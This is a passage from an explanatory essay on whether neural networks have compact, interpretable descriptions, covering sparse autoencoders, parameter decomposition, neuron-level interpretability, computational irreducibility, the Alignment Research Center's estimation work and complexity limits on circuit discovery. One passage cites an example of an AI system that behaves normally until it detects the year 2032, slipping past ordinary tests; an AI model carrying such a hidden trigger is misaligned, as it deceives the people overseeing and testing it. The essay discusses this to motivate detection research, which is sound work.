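A graph for one prompt may fit on a page, but the dictionary behind it for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Suppose an 18-layer model has 4,000 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. Its feed-forward layers contain 144 million weights. A dictionary of only a million features would contain about 10.5 billion weights, because each feature needs one list of 1,000 input weights and an average of 9.5 lists of 1,000 output weights. Replacing the layers with this dictionary would make the computation on each prompt simpler to describe,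 but the complete description would be about 73 times as long.

A small error can also mean a large loss of ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a good sparse autoencoder at one layer of a language model usually reduces its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq points out that researchers tend to report such errors on a scale that makes them look minor, even though the last small improvements in a model's loss require the most computing power.

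Features that look meaningful may also have nothing to do with training. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a study in which brain scans, analysed with the standard statistics of the time, appeared to show social emotions in a dead fish. Sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

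### Units that can hide a short description

The choice of units affects how long a description has to be. For example, a layer might multiply its two inputs by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Every weight affects the result for almost every input, so no weight seems to have a separate function. But the matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. The first, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), responds only to the total of the inputs, and the second, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), responds only to their difference. The first matrix alone produces the layer's output of (20, 20) for the input (5, 5), and the second alone produces its output of (8, −8) for (4, −4).

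Parameter decomposition looks for such pieces in trained networks. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input. A component counts as unnecessary for an input only if the output stays about the same even when the component is removed in the most damaging combination with other unnecessary ones. Milder tests can miss parts that only matter together, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that this casts doubt on most earlier methods of finding subnetworks.

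The components are parts of the network itself, unlike those of a replacement model, and the method also works on attention layers. So far, the team has applied it to a small language model and interpreted parts of the resulting graphs. One participant in a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* said that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every word. To get an algorithm from a fine-grained list of components, someone still has to work out what the components do together.

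In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could still do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

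In one task, a model used two neurons and one attention head to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguished single from double. The attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text. This is a complete algorithm that a person can follow weight by weight.

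Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results show that a network trained to have small circuits can learn them. An ordinary model may use the same procedures in a tangled form, or it may need less computing power because it uses different ones.

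### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition.

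Cammarata has made preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By these estimates, about 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable by its most generous measure.

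Better tools and newer models account for some of this difference, but the figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as ordinary growth from one concept to related ones. Someone who wanted a single short rule for when the neuron fires might count three jobs. Cammarata says the percentage changes with such choices and with how many weak activations one includes, and warns against relying on it too heavily.

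Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show that a neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things when researchers describe only its inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B responds to text about the Gospels and to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activated the neuron had not mentioned John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

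They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Individual neurons may therefore be interpretable while the computation is spread across many of them.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how readable neurons could be consistent with the evidence for superposition. Linsefors expects directions to overlap in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not among the neurons of the feed-forward step (also called the MLP), where interference would cause too much noise. Part of the evidence is that parameter decomposition found fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

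Neurons can give a compact account only if few of them matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

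Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
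- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better than a person's impression that a description looks right. But random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions work best for strong activations.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that covers 23 models, measures how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that are not mixtures of experts. In the model that Tigges and colleagues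 studied, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of active neurons if the count includes an expert they had left untouched.

A description of every neuron in a model could be compact and still be more than a person could understand. The Gemma figures imply that the largest model, with 27 billion weights, has about 1.3 million neurons. If a sentence of 100 characters described each neuron well enough, the descriptions would fill about 44,000 pages, or 150 books. That is about 400 times shorter than the weights at 16 bits each, although it leaves out the attention layers and the strengths of the connections. But an account of how the model chose one token would have to mention 286,000 neurons, whose descriptions would fill about 9,500 pages.

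### Structure not yet found, or none to find

Every account of a language model so far leaves something unexplained, such as an error term, a weak activation or a prompt with an unreadable graph. The missing part may have structure that researchers have not found. The ReLU layer in modular addition networks was unexplained until Yip and colleagues found the integral that it approximates. The unexplained step in GPT-J, where two helices become one, may have a formula too. The graphs also fail for known reasons unrelated to whether the model is compressible, such as fixed attention patterns.

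The other possibility is that much of the remainder consists of facts and exceptions with nothing in common, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. The rising number of neurons per token fits this view. If larger models improved mainly by finding more general procedures, we might expect the number to level off. But larger models could also run more short procedures at once, so the rise is compatible with both possibilities.

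Some of the remainder may be neither procedure nor fact. In the modular addition network, most of what the algorithm left out was noise, and removing it lowered the loss. Removing the remainder in the language models raises the loss, so at least part of it is useful. Even the 2.9 per cent rise that Tigges and colleagues allow may be significant. If every doubling of computing power lowered a model's loss by 3 per cent, a 2.9 per cent rise would cancel almost all the gain from one doubling.

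The J-lens, a method described in Transformer Circuits Thread, leaves a much larger remainder. It looks for the unspoken words that a model is reasoning with. Viswanath quotes the researchers as saying that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and reports an experiment on the rest in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Adding only the part of a concept that the J-lens does not cover made the related word much more likely, even though the model never named the concept when asked. The uncovered part therefore affected the model's output, and a different tool could still read the concept from it.

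A single discovery can show that the unexplained remainder has structure, but failed searches can't prove that it has none, just as failing to compress a string of bits doesn't prove that it can't be compressed. The best available evidence is how quickly the remainder shrinks as descriptions get longer. If a few more rules removed most of it, this would suggest that researchers were close to a compact account. If each tenfold increase in the number of rules only halved it, reducing it to 1 per cent of its original size would take more than a million times as many rules.

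The answer also depends on the text researchers use to test a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original aim of interpretability was to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description fitted to ordinary text could leave out the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

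## Whether behaviour can be predicted without running the network

If part of what a network does has no shorter description, running the network may be the only way to learn what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no procedure can predict its future state faster than working through all its steps. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that a computer updates one step at a time by a fixed rule.

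Some cellular automata have shortcuts that predict a later state without running every step. In rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was black at the start. This works for any power of two, so seven such jumps can cover a million steps. In rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and the cell and its right neighbour were both white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Wolfram conjectures that rule 30 has no such shortcut.

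Irreducibility is different from incompressibility. Rule 30 takes eight bits to write down, one for each possible combination of three cells, and it describes every step exactly. A network could likewise follow a compact algorithm whose results nobody can predict without running it.

### Training as a search for whatever works

Wolfram (2024) argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. He argues that these computations are typically irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their results is to run them.

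One of Wolfram's experiments used cellular automata with three colours, whose rules list a new colour for each of 27 combinations of neighbouring cells. A program began with a blank rule, changed one entry at a time at random, and discarded any change that moved the lifetime of the resulting pattern further from 40 steps. It found rules whose pattern grows from a single cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps. Different runs found very different rules, and Wolfram saw nothing in the patterns that resembled a mechanism for counting to 40.

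In another experiment, each position in a grid could use either of two rules, and the pattern had to last 50 steps. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, with the second rule in just one place, but random changes usually led to a complicated one. He compares these complicated solutions to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, and concludes that we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained system. He does expect "pockets of computational reducibility", parts of the behaviour that follow simpler laws, but doubts that these will always be the parts we care about.

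These experiments don't show that trained systems lack compact descriptions, since each automaton that lasts 40 steps is fully described by a table of 27 entries with three options each, or about 43 bits. Wolfram lacks an explanation of why those 43 bits produce a lifetime of 40 steps rather than 39. Large language models present the opposite difficulty, because the known description is enormous while each run is short.

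The search also did nothing to favour simple solutions. Each automaton only had to succeed from one starting cell, so Bushnaq's argument from generalisation doesn't apply to it. The networks that learned modular addition did develop a mechanism, but they had to answer questions they weren't trained on, and their training method favoured small weights. Wolfram also trained grids of rules to compute a function from examples and again saw no mechanism, but his evidence is mainly that pictures of the computation look complicated. The activations in a modular addition network also look complicated until someone checks them for waves.

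A transformer with 100 layers does 100 rounds of computation in each forward pass, whether the question is easy or hard, so it can't work through a million steps of rule 30 one after another in a single pass. Irreducibility matters more when a model writes a long answer, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. A 10,000-token answer from this model takes a million rounds of computation, one after another. Even if we understood every pass, we might have to generate the whole answer to find out how it ends.

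### Unpredictable details and predictable averages

The blog post *The limited upside of interpretability* applies the idea to advanced AI systems together with their surroundings. It relies on an analogy with ecology and quotes Beckage and colleagues, who give three reasons why ecosystems are irreducible. Nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, species interact in complicated ways, and organisms create new opportunities. According to the post, all three are likely to apply to advanced AI. It concludes that the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is generally to run it in that exact environment, and that studying its internal data offers no shortcut.

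The analogy is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts but a weaker reason to doubt explanations. Beckage and colleagues say that ecologists can often explain an event in hindsight even though they could not have predicted it. An algorithmic explanation of a network likewise describes how the network gets from an input to an output, and it doesn't have to provide a faster way to compute that output.

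A system's average behaviour can also be predictable when its details are irreducible. Ecologists may be unable to say which tree species will fill a particular gap in a forest, yet predict the forest's overall composition fairly well. *The limited upside of interpretability* accepts this but warns that such predictions cover only a few aspects of a system, and that local interactions in ecosystems often matter too much to average out.

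A reader replied that someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. If researchers found that an unfamiliar chess network searched ahead and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess that it was a good player before it had played a game. The argument from irreducibility therefore applies only to exact predictions of long sequences of events, while many important questions about a network are about what it tends to do.

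### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to tell whether AI systems are safe, expects the opposite of Wolfram. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights, and the Center believes that this too must have an explanation in the network's structure.

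Because the principle is too vague to prove or refute, Eric Neyman of the Center turned it into a precise conjecture in 2025. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it for reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. The circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the length of its input), such that:

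1. For every circuit C that has property P, there is a string π for which V(C, π) = 1, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs completely, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 cases. The chance of no cases at all is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and in general it is about

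(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some feature that a verifier can check quickly, and that very few random circuits have such a feature.

The verifier can't succeed just by trying inputs. If n is 100, a typical random circuit violates property P on only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs, so testing would almost never find a violation. The advice only has to be good evidence for the property, not a proof, because the second condition lets the verifier wrongly accept a few circuits. If that condition covered all circuits without property P instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every circuit with the property would then have a short proof of it, which most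 computer scientists doubt.

An explanation in this sense need not be compact. If the permitted length is the square of the circuit's size, the advice for a circuit with a million gates can be a trillion symbols long. The Alignment Research Center thinks that advice about as long as the circuit is probably enough, but for a language model, the corresponding explanation could still be as long as the weights. The Center also says that it isn't looking for explanations that people can understand. The conjecture therefore supports the claim that striking behaviour has an explanation, but doesn't imply that the explanation is short, readable or easy to find.

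Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Such a version needs random networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They found that wide, deep networks do this only if the nonlinear function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so the outputs of deep ReLU networks for different inputs grow more alike with each layer. Subtracting the average from ReLU prevents this. The coincidence to explain would then be that no input in a given set makes every output negative.

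In their view, a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. A refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models. The second inference is weaker because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, so one family of contrived exceptions could refute it, and training might never produce anything like them.

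### Estimating an average without samples

In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete goal, which Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The Center wants to calculate the average from the weights, without running the network.

The average output of a single ReLU unit is easy to predict without running it. If the unit's summed input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the unit's outputs on 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

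Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the calculation to whole networks with random weights. Their method keeps a summary of how the activations at each layer are distributed over all possible inputs:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, which is normal.
2. Use each weight matrix to calculate the mean of every unit's sum and how the sums vary together.
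3. Work out how the nonlinear function changes these quantities, and repeat for the next layer.
4. For more accuracy, also track cumulants of higher order, which measure how the distribution departs from a normal one.

For networks of a fixed depth, they prove that the best version needs far less computation than sampling does. If n is the number of units per layer and ε is the target error, the running times are proportional to

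- n²/ε² for sampling
- n/ε² for the new method.

The proof requires a fairly small target error and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised them.

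The advantage was larger for rare events. In networks with three ReLU layers and a final threshold, the researchers estimated how often a value would exceed the threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running a network 5,695 times. Sampling that many inputs will usually find no examples of an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695, so it is useless for estimating how often such events occur. The new method's typical error was below 30 per cent even for events about 100 times rarer than that. In *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton of the Center illustrates why such events matter with an AI system that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs might never reveal the change.

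These results refute the claim that running a network is always the most efficient way to learn about its behaviour. They also show that a network can be predictable without having a compact description, since random weights are almost certainly incompressible and the method has to read all of them. Rule 30, by contrast, has a very short description but no known shortcut for predicting its behaviour.

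Random networks are a favourable case, however, because their activations stay close to a normal distribution. A few statistics therefore capture most of what matters, much as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Training can create specific relationships among many units that such statistics miss. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for human text.

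The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator advice about which relationships to track and updating that advice after every training step. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. If so, it would be a compressed description of the weights, and predicting a trained network would depend on finding that description first.

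Wu and colleagues make what they call a bold conjecture, that an analysis of this kind can match any method of estimation if the researchers know how training produced the weights. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. There is still very little evidence that the conjecture holds for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of this work, says that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

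### Descriptions that exist but are hard to find

A program can have a short description that nobody can recover, as the output of a good cipher can. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless if someone had disguised them this way, so it wants to watch training and record structure as it forms.

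Finding the relevant parts of a network can be infeasible even if nobody has disguised them. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a given network has a sufficient circuit of at most u units, either for one input or for all inputs. A circuit here is a set of the network's units and the connections among them, and it is sufficient if it produces the same output as the whole network with everything else removed.

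They proved that both versions are NP-hard, by showing how to turn a well-known hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose we have a list of people and friendships and want to know whether k of the people are all friends with one another. From the list, we can build a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each friendship and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of

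k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units only if there are k such people. For three mutual friends, the circuit contains three friendships, three people and the two extra units, which makes eight. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of friends quickly, and it would solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

No fast method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many related questions, such as which units someone must remove or replace to change an output. Most were also hard, even for networks with few layers. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is probably even harder than finding one that works on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this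 partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

Some weaker problems have fast solutions. One is to find a sufficient circuit and one unit it can't do without. We can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units present just before the change form the circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. The circuit may also contain any number of unnecessary units. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much this way, so it is good at finding such circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones.

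These worst-case results mean that no fast method works for every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle about friendships. Training might produce networks that are much easier to analyse, as it did for modular addition. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also show that some of the hard questions about single inputs can be translated into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice.

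The hardness results mainly undermine the hope that complete access to a network makes its explanation easy to extract. They are not evidence against the existence of compact algorithms. Every network has a smallest sufficient circuit, even if it is hard to find, and an algorithmic explanation doesn't have to use the smallest possible set of units.

### A microprocessor with a known algorithm

One way to judge a method of explanation is to try it on a device that certainly has an algorithmic level. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, to see whether they would reveal how it works. (Kording later argued, with Lillicrap, that trained networks may have no compact explanation.)

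The chip has 3,510 transistors. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed every connection, which made it possible to simulate it accurately enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, including the state of every transistor, and the researchers could change anything in it. Their access to the chip was therefore much like having all of a neural network's weights and activations.

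Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, small stores inside the chip. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method should have led towards this account.

Jonas and Kording first considered an analysis that had sorted the chip's transistors into several types by their connections. Some types matched functions, such as storing a value or controlling a register. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting revealed nothing like the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

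They then disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researchers also analysed the transistors' activity in several standard ways and found interesting patterns, but nothing that described how the chip processes information.

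Failing to find an algorithm with these methods is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But the study doesn't imply that trained networks have a hidden algorithm, because engineers deliberately divided the chip into parts with separate functions, and nobody does this for a network. The experiments were also limited, and the researchers thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game.

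Interchange interventions would probably have worked better, because an investigator could have used them to test directly whether eight particular wires held one of the numbers to be added. However, the investigator would have needed a candidate algorithm, which the chip's designers could supply but a trained network's developers usually cannot.
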